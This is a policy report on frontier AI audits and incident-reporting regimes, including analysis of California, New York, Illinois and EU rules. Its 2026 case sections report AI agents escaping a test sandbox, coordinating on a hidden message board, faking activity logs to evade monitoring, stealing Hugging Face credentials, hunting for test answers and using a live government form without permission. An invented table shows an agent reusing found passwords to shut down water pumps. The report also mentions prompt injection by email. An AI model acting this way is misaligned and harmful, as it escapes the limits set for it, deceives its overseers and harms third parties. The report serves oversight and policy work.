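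Rotating auditors is a common way to protect their independence in finance. In the United States, the lead partner on a public company's audit must step down after five years, and EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten. An auditor has less reason to overlook a problem if a successor will soon see the files. Rotation is harder in AI while there are so few auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, people who recently left an AI company could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit.

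A more thorough solution is to have someone else pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require this at level 3, and they called for progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the legislature could extend that charge to cover audits by firms the state chooses.

The auditor could also owe duties directly to the regulator. In Illinois, the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report, and redactions are also allowed when the state requests access. The law does not require an auditor who discovers a serious danger to tell the state. Brundage and colleagues think that regulators should sometimes receive the full report. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

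### Finding and licensing qualified auditors

Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, argued that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the pool of auditors will be small at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Joint teams could solve much of this problem. With about five frontier developers, level 2 audits would cost around $5 million a year in total, so a few good teams would be enough. But that is very little for the Big Four, and Homewood and colleagues question whether these firms would find the market attractive.

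Many of the people who know most about frontier AI also own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Fear of lawsuits could also keep auditors away from the most dangerous systems, since developers have far more money for lawyers. They recommend a limited safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice.

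It also proposes an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification and additional ones in fields such as biosecurity. Academics could train for accreditation and work on audits part-time. A separate body would inspect the auditors, repeat some of their work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies.

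If a law lets only accredited auditors perform audits, accreditation becomes a licence. Whether auditors should need a licence is disputed at the federal level. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

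If auditors needed a licence, the government could revoke the licence of one that approves everything. Illinois can fine a developer for failing to get an audit, but its law sets no penalty for an auditor who does one badly. Strict licensing, however, could leave developers with almost nobody to hire. Brundage and colleagues' accreditation scheme offers a compromise by letting specialists without accreditation do limited technical work. A federal law could license only the lead auditors, who would be responsible for the whole audit and could bring in unlicensed experts as needed.

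## How an incident reporting system is designed

Incident reporting lets people who notice harm from AI, or a near miss, tell an organisation that can act on it. An annual audit checks what the developer did, but much of the harm happens in hospitals, offices and homes, which the auditor does not observe.

### From hazard to harm

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) divides the path to harm into four stages. A hazard is a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm. A hazard becomes a hazardous situation once the system is in an environment where it could cause that harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, usually because of something outside the system's control. A harm event is one that caused harm.

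The table follows an invented AI agent through the stages.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | In tests, an agent that lacks permission for a task searches nearby files for passwords and uses them |
| Hazardous situation | A water company gives the agent access to its network, where engineers have saved passwords in shared files |
| Near miss | The agent logs in to the pump controls and orders a shutdown, and an engineer notices in time and cancels it |
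| Harm event | The agent orders the shutdown at night, nobody notices, and a hospital loses its water |

Wei and Heim use "incident" only for near misses and harm events. Hazards and hazardous situations are conditions, which they call "issues". Testers can find an issue before anything happens, but often only the people present know about an incident, so one reporting form may not suit both.

Other organisations use the words differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". Wei and Heim would therefore class the cancelled shutdown as an incident, while the OECD would class it as a hazard. Combined figures from two databases may mix different kinds of events for the same reason. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident,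 which countries can adapt to their own laws. The framework is meant to reduce such differences.

Incidents can also be grouped into safety, rights and security incidents. In a safety incident, an AI system harms or nearly harms people, property or the environment, as when the pumps stop. In a rights incident, the system violates someone's legal or human rights, for example by discriminating against an ethnic minority when it chooses which households to disconnect. In a security incident, an outsider exploits a weakness in the AI system, for example by hiding an instruction in an email that makes the agent reveal its passwords.

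One incident can involve a safety failure, a security weakness and discrimination, but each needs a different response. Details of a safety failure help other users avoid it, while details of an unfixed security weakness can help attackers. A victim of discrimination may want a decision reversed, which a technical bulletin can't do.

### The case for a British system

*AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper by Shaffer Shane for CLTR, argued that the UK government was too likely to learn about new kinds of AI harm from the news. An incident reporting system would serve three purposes. Officials could monitor how AI causes harm in real use and adjust regulation in response. They could coordinate an urgent response to a major incident and then investigate its causes. They could also spot early signs of larger dangers, and the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the government's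 central risk team could use these signs in their assessments.

Some British regulators would receive some reports, but Shaffer Shane found that these were unlikely to capture the new harms from frontier AI. The paper names four gaps:

- failures of highly capable general models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goal
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
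- misuse, such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves

Shaffer Shane recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending the standard under which departments already publish details of their algorithms. Shaffer Shane also recommended asking regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and building a team that could monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database.

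Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* reports that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, a figure from an OECD database. The OECD's software searches the web for news reports of AI incidents and classifies them. Digital Watch's examples include a fake recording or image of the politician Keir Starmer and historically inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers from Google's Gemini, so the total includes incidents with very different levels of harm.

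A count of news stories, such as the OECD figure, can't show how often AI systems fail and is rather weak evidence of the scale of the harm. Journalists miss failures inside companies and most near misses, and they write more about AI when the public is interested in it. The count also doesn't measure how many people used AI without trouble. Other collections have very different totals. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers maintain, had 547 separate incidents in September 2023, drawn from 2,813 reports. A similar collection had just over 1,100 entries in July 2023.

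The British government has since taken partial steps. In its guidance *Report an AI incident*, the environment department (Defra) tells staff to report first and investigate later, and promises not to penalise anyone who reports in good faith. But most of the incidents it lists involve sensitive data reaching an AI tool, and the form does not obviously cover a case such as an AI system wrongly refusing a farmer a payment. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, a government answer to a parliamentary question, acknowledges that no single compulsory mechanism counts the AI tools in use across departments. This will make it hard for officials to count the failures of unlisted tools.

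A minister's answer of 27 March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a cybersecurity bill that would require providers of essential services, including some private ones, to report serious incidents in their networks to a regulator. They would have to report these whatever the cause, including the failure of a machine-learning system. A British water company would probably have to report the pump shutdown, but the maker of an AI companion that encouraged a user to commit suicide would not have to report that, at least under the provision the minister described.

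### Seven choices

To work out how an American system might operate, Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then described reporting systems in terms of seven design choices.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for them |
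| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies or governments may report; a company, a private database or a public body may receive |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| Stage | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential (a few trusted people know who reported) or anonymous (nobody else knows) |
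| Response | Sharing with trusted organisations, publication, investigation or penalties |

Wei and Heim reviewed 30 earlier articles on AI, and only three covered all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 18 did not make clear whether reporting would be compulsory.

One lesson from the nine industries is that many kinds of people should be able to report. Pesticides can harm farm workers, neighbours and people who eat the crop, so reports in the United States come from workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, among others. Similarly, an AI developer may never hear about a failure in a customer's product. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make the same point about models with public weights, which run on computers the developer can't see. They want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that adapt, sell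 and use a model.

People also tend to complain to the business they bought from. In a European Commission poll, 81 percent of consumers who had reported a product problem had told the shop or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only 10 percent a public authority. A government that relies only on an AI hotline will miss most of what users know. Companies that sell AI services therefore need their own reporting channels and a way to pass serious reports on to the government.

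Having many reporting channels makes it hard to combine the results. In American cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model. It takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and forwards each to the right agency. Nuclear regulators filter reports by level, so the international system mainly receives those that other countries can learn from.

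Wei and Heim picked industries with established, well-documented incident reporting systems, so their sample is better for finding good practices than for judging how often incident reporting fails. They also did not weigh the costs of incident reporting against its benefits.

### Learning and accountability

A pilot who misheard an instruction and nearly hit another aircraft has information that every other pilot could use. But the pilot has a good reason not to tell the regulator if doing so might mean losing their licence.

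American aviation deals with this by sending such reports to an organisation that can't punish anyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA has run since the 1970s for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The FAA involved the industry early in the system's design. The system has received more than two million reports. Convergence Analysis, a research group, credits it with drastically reducing the fatality rate in its early years, but so much else in aviation changed over the same period that its contribution is hard to isolate.

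A system meant to hold companies accountable needs nearly the opposite features. Investigators need names so they can ask questions and check the answers. Victims and the public want to know which company was responsible, and the regulator has to be able to impose a penalty.

A simple calculation shows when the threat of a penalty discourages reporting. Suppose a company faces a penalty F for a failure and a further penalty L if it hides the failure and someone finds out. The chance of discovery is d. Reporting costs F, while silence costs d × (F + L) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

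d > F / (F + L)

If the penalty for a failure and the additional penalty for hiding it are both $1 million, reporting saves the company money only when the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. The chance is far higher than that if the failure cuts off a hospital's water. A near miss that one engineer saw might have a 5 percent chance of coming out, and the penalty for hiding it would then have to be 19 times the penalty for the failure itself. If the regulator instead waives the penalty for failures that companies report, reporting brings no penalty, while staying silent still risks one. Aviation's promise of limited immunity works in much this way. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which a regulator may be unable to prevent and a safe harbour would only partly address.

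Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals in practice, and suggest that a government wanting both may need to build two systems. Aviation has several. Airlines must report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates causes but has no regulatory power. The Federal Aviation Administration also runs a public hotline, and reports to it can lead to enforcement.

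The aviation model has not transferred well to rail. The American rail regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI may be closer to rail than to aviation, since developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. If an AI agency copied the FAA's close relationship with the companies it regulates, that would also raise concerns about regulatory capture.

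### How much a good system catches

Wei and Heim cite an estimate, from a 2015 study by wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer, that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase*, a 2015 AviationPros news item on a Dolbeer report for the FAA from that year, gives a much lower figure of 47 percent for strikes from 2009 to 2013, up from 42 percent in the previous five years.

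The lower figure seems to include private flying, which may explain the difference. Commercial aircraft accounted for 85 percent of reported strikes in 2024. Assuming a similar split in earlier years, the two estimates would agree if private pilots reported only about one strike in eight. This is a guess, but if it is right, a reporting system can work very well for large, organised companies and badly for everyone else.

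The success with commercial aircraft came partly from having many channels. Most reports came through one central form, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added details to another 7 percent that others had filed. By 2024 the total had reached 22,372 strikes, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). For 16 percent of them, the database had more than one type of report.

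Overlap between reports from different sources lets analysts estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose companies report 60 AI incidents in a year, users report 40, and 20 appear on both lists. Users reported a third of the incidents on the companies' list. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 120, of which 40 reached neither list. The estimate is probably too low, because both groups are more likely to report dramatic incidents than quiet ones.

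The number of incident reports can rise without an increase in danger. According to AIN's *Wildlife Strikes Reports Continue to Increase*, reported wildlife strikes on aircraft grew from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, while strikes that damaged an aircraft peaked at 764 in 2000 and fell to 605 by 2013. People had become better at reporting harmless collisions. Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting mandatory, because it already had enough reports to follow national trends.

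AI incidents will be harder to count than bird strikes on aircraft. A bird leaves feathers and sometimes a dent, and a laboratory at the Smithsonian Institution can identify the species. But someone whose job application is rejected because of a faulty AI system may never learn that AI was involved.

### Mandatory, voluntary and mixed systems

Dolbeer's conclusion about birds does not apply to every industry. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that voluntary reporting in American healthcare misses many incidents. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary system collected 176 from the state in about the same period. Only 103 providers had registered for another voluntary scheme, in a country with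 6,129 hospitals.

The New York comparison may overstate the effect of compulsion, because the two systems may have counted different things. The voluntary one asked only for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. Dixon and Frase also report that between 2016 and 2021, US road safety officials investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance, and that they recorded 522 crashes in under two years after a 2021 order made reporting compulsory. These figures are not directly comparable either, because an investigation is not the same as a report and more of these cars were on the road in the later period. Even so, the gaps are so large that compulsion probably explains a good part of them.

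Mandatory reporting can also change how companies behave. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent, perhaps because companies became more careful.

The weakness of a mandate is that people report what the law describes and little else. Dixon and Frase therefore propose a mixture:

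| Channel | Who reports | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Companies and other organisations that the law names | Consistent data on serious harm | Misses anything outside the legal definition |
| Voluntary | Individuals and organisations with no duty to report | Incidents outside the legal definition | Few may take part |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdog groups | New and unexpected harms | Patchy, and often short of technical detail |

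One authority would set minimum requirements for all three channels, so that hospital and transport regulators would collect comparable information. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. AI systems might carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would save technical data from the moment of failure. Companies may resist the recorder because its data could reveal trade secrets.

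The hybrid is the most convincing of the general designs, because each channel covers some of what the others miss. But Dixon and Frase leave the hardest part of the mandatory channel, deciding which incidents it covers, to later research. They also put voluntary and mandatory reports into one framework but say little about how to reassure employees that a voluntary report won't lead to a fine. A separate agency could run the voluntary channel to address this, as NASA does in aviation.

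### Whether to collect near misses

Most failures do no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and under 1 percent caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harm event. If AI is at all similar, an agency that collects only reports of harm will have little data, and will get it only after people have been hurt. A near miss often reveals the same weakness without the harm.

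The same ratio is also the best argument against collecting near misses. At 300 near misses per harm event, ten harm events a year would bring 3,000 reports, which a small team could read. But AI services handle so many requests that the total could be far higher. If a company receives 100 million requests a day and its filters block one in 100,000 as dangerous, counting each block as a near miss would produce 1,000 reports a day, or 365,000 a year, nearly all of them about safeguards that worked.

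Under Wei and Heim's definition, a near miss normally ends well because of something beyond the system's control. A regulator could therefore require a report only when the system's own safeguards had failed and a person, another company or luck had prevented the harm. This rule would exclude the blocked requests but still cover the cancelled pump shutdown. The regulator could also ask for monthly totals of the common cases and full reports only of new ones.

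Definitions need to be precise because companies use vague ones to avoid reporting. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that a defect existed or that it concerned safety, and one of them later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13 percent in states that closed this loophole. The danger is greater for near misses, because whether an event "could have caused harm" is a matter of opinion, and a company's lawyers can argue that it could not.

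Under-reporting is the hardest objection to answer. A harm event usually has a victim who may complain, but the only witness to a near miss may be an employee of the company concerned. Fear of exposure persists even when reports are anonymous. In one survey, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more willing to report if courts could not obtain the reports. A mandate to report near misses would be almost impossible to enforce and would mostly burden honest companies. Safety experts widely agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, so a voluntary and protected channel is the better choice. Its reports will show what kinds of failure occur, but officials should not use them to rank companies, because the company with the most reports may have the most candid staff.

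### A design for learning from AI agents

If a government wants to learn how AI agents fail at work in time to prevent the same failure elsewhere, Wei and Heim's seven dimensions lead to a fairly definite design.

| Dimension | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | A separate mandatory system handles serious harm and penalties |
| Who reports to whom | Employees of developers, and of businesses that use agents, report to an agency that can't punish anyone | They see failures that never reach the news |
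| Type of incident | Safety; the agency forwards security weaknesses to a cybersecurity body and rights complaints to a regulator | Attackers could use the first, and victims of the second need a remedy |
| Stage | Near misses in which the agent's own safeguards failed, and minor harm events | This keeps the number of reports manageable |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a ban on retaliation by employers | Nobody could enforce a duty to report what one person saw |
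| Anonymity | Confidential | Staff can ask questions, which a fully anonymous report prevents |
| Response | Investigation of patterns, then public bulletins that name no company | Other businesses can act on the warning |

The system could accept reports from employees whose companies have not joined. The rail scheme depended on companies signing up, and most never did. In the United States, CAISI has the technical staff to run such a system, but if Congress gave it a role in approving model releases, developers' employees might stop trusting it. An agency without that role would be a safer choice to run the system, even if it had to hire its own experts.

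In the water company's case, the engineer who cancelled the shutdown would fill in a short form that evening, describing the agent's task, what it could access, what it did and what stopped it. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easy to file, and this one should take minutes. An investigator would phone with questions, then delete the names of the engineer and the company. The investigator would also search earlier reports, and might find that agents from two other developers had used saved passwords at a port and a hospital. The agency would warn every subscriber to remove passwords from files that agents can read, and ask developers to test for this behaviour.

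If the pumps had stopped and patients had been hurt, the water company would have had to report to the regulator under the mandatory system, even though the engineer had filed a confidential report.

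## Incident reporting rules tested by the events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the hosting company Hugging Face. It was one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models attacking another company without anyone telling them to. California and the EU already had incident reporting rules in force, but it was unclear whether either set covered the attack.

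### How the incidents became known

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, which had reduced safeguards and no authorised internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test. An internal research model was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. By 12 July they had taken passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face's servers in four regions.

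Hugging Face detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the break-in the next day, then told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. It could have known sooner, because an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was.

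Other cases followed, and companies were often slow to disclose them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May.

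In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form and submitted that. It filed 20 applications across May and August, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

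Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened the delay by a few days at most. Such a deadline can even favour a company that monitors its models badly, because discovering an incident later gives it a later deadline.

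### The Hugging Face case under California's law

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that members of the public can report them too. Hugging Face could therefore have used the same channel.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What happened in the Hugging Face case | Covered? |
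|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far fewer than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no sign of $1 billion in damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
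| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents sent each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Disputed |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

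The first three rows support Snow, but the deception clause is less clear. It is the only clause that excludes evaluations, and it excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and faking activity logs was not part of the task. The first message on the agents' board also dates from a training run in May, which was not an evaluation.

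A state lawyer would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The lawyer could reasonably argue that it did, because OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But "materially" is vague, and a developer deciding whether to file has an incentive to read it narrowly.

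State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the case. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack, so the state may learn the details anyway, but an investigation that starts after a public announcement can't provide early warning.

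### New York, Illinois and the deadlines

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 would probably have led to the same result as in California if they had been in force in July, because Fischer and Presta find that both laws use essentially the same definition as California's. They conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. That wording, which later amendments removed, fits the Hugging Face attack much better.

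The deadlines differ more than the definitions. The last two columns of the table show when a report on the Hugging Face case would have been due, assuming that the case was reportable and that the New York and Illinois laws were already in force.

| Rule | Deadline | Counting from 20 July | Counting from late May |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August | Mid-June |
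| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 23 July | Around the start of June |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents | 25 July | Around the start of June |

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July came before all the dates in the third column, so the argument over 72 hours or 15 days mattered less in this case than when OpenAI discovered the problem. If discovery means the moment any employee sees the behaviour, a report was due weeks before the attack. Defining it as the moment a responsible manager understands the behaviour gives a badly organised company more time. A law could start the reporting period when any team responsible for security or testing has the relevant facts, which would give companies a reason to pass warnings upwards.

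Criminal law does not fill the gap. The US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI agent acts on its own, no person clearly fits that description.

### Whether the EU duty applied

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, but this does not show whether the law required it to do so.

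The act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results. The first two, death or serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, did not occur. Hugging Face kept running, and it is not critical infrastructure like a power grid or a hospital. The third is a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. The agents obtained some private data, which would matter if it identified people, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment. Cleaning up servers in four regions costs money, but a court might not consider that harm serious.

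The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets a deadline for reporting them. But neither document can widen the definition in the act, and Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. Under the guidance, a developer should report an attack like this one, but it could reasonably argue that the text of the act doesn't require it to.

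Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because they keep it in-house. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to run such a test, but its agents attacked a real company.

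*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare article, concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This is partly because of the mix of models involved. OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on the market. Sol agents repeated one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The testing exemption is hard to apply to a model that customers can already buy. If the pre-release model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better case for not reporting, even though the attack would have been almost as serious. The duty to report an escape to the EU should not depend on which models were involved.

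OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on the RubyGems case, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported that agents had taken over a German website as a message board. Euractiv wrote in September that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that it had, and is more convincing because it cites confirmation from a named Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The takeover happened in the spring, so a report filed in the autumn would hardly meet the requirement to report "without undue delay".

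The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. The inquiry also covers Anthropic and raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its decision could settle the scope of the reporting duty for all companies. The Commission's reporting template already makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

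### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, uses the Hugging Face case to show where the American and European rules fall short. Each of its seven recommendations addresses a gap that the case exposed, though some would cost much more than others.

Kara would extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The attack harmed Hugging Face, but the earlier events inside OpenAI were near misses, and a duty to report them could have alerted officials about six weeks before the break-in. The drawbacks are that such a duty would produce a large number of reports and is hard to enforce when one employee is the only witness. Enforcement is less of a problem for AI agents in a developer's own systems, because their actions leave computer records that an inspector can check later. A narrow duty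 to report agents that get past the developer's controls would therefore be workable, even if a general duty to report near misses is not.

The brief would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would end the argument over the EU's testing exemption and California's exclusion for evaluations. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, so a badly written rule would flood regulators with reports of tests that went as planned. Lawmakers could avoid most of these reports by requiring one only when a model acts outside the limits of the test.

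Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation. Neither California nor the EU required one for the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine. An investigation takes time from the engineers fixing the problem and exposes trade secrets to outsiders. These burdens are reasonable after an attack on another company but would be excessive for a minor incident.

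Victims would benefit from a more reliable way to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. Hugging Face spent several days without knowing who had attacked it, and in the RubyGems case identification took about four months. Matching a victim's records against the developer's would work better than making agents carry an identifier, because an agent that steals passwords may not keep its identifier. Developers would have to answer requests for these records quickly and protect the privacy of ordinary customers whose agents appear in them.

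Kara also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case faked their logs, so an investigator would need separate records that no agent can alter, such as network traffic and the agents' written reasoning. Securing these records would probably cost more than storing them, because they would contain stolen passwords and working methods of attack, and the developer would have to guard them nearly as well as its model weights.

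Governments would test safe harbours for companies that report in good faith, to encourage early and candid reports. OpenAI filed no report about RubyGems. California opened an investigation after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement, and companies that saw this may conclude that staying silent is safer. A safe harbour would take away some of the public's power to punish companies, but a pilot would limit that loss while officials find out whether companies report more.

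Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, officials would check the fixes, and the industry would share the lessons. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, yet the EU rules do not require developers to share routinely what they learn. Fixing a failure properly can slow a developer's other work, and OpenAI delayed some of its frontier training runs as part of its response. Sharing lessons early is also risky, because describing a weakness helps attackers exploit it before other companies have fixed it in their own systems.

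If lawmakers adopt only one of the seven measures, it should be coverage of training, evaluation and internal use. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during these activities, and the other six measures do little for an incident that the law does not cover.

### Company post-mortems and independent investigations

OpenAI published its own account of the attack on 26 August, after consulting the security company CrowdStrike. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate report the same day.

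The company's account is more informative than critics of self-investigation might expect. In it, OpenAI admits that a team had noticed the problem in May. OpenAI also explains the agents' motives in detail, which it could do because it was able to read their reasoning and study how they had changed during training. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks kept trying more extreme methods. Many already had the answer but continued because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Developers can act on these findings immediately, for example by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

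OpenAI has explained much less about why the warning in May did not reach the right people. It says it is still reviewing the practices involved. The outside investigators could not answer the question because they had agreed to study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They had also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report did not really discuss OpenAI's "organizational failures".

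The RubyGems case shows another limit of company post-mortems. The researchers who discovered it say agents tried to exploit a newly found security flaw. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. The researchers can't see OpenAI's internal records, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer. An independent investigator with access to the records could probably determine whether the agents tried to exploit the flaw.

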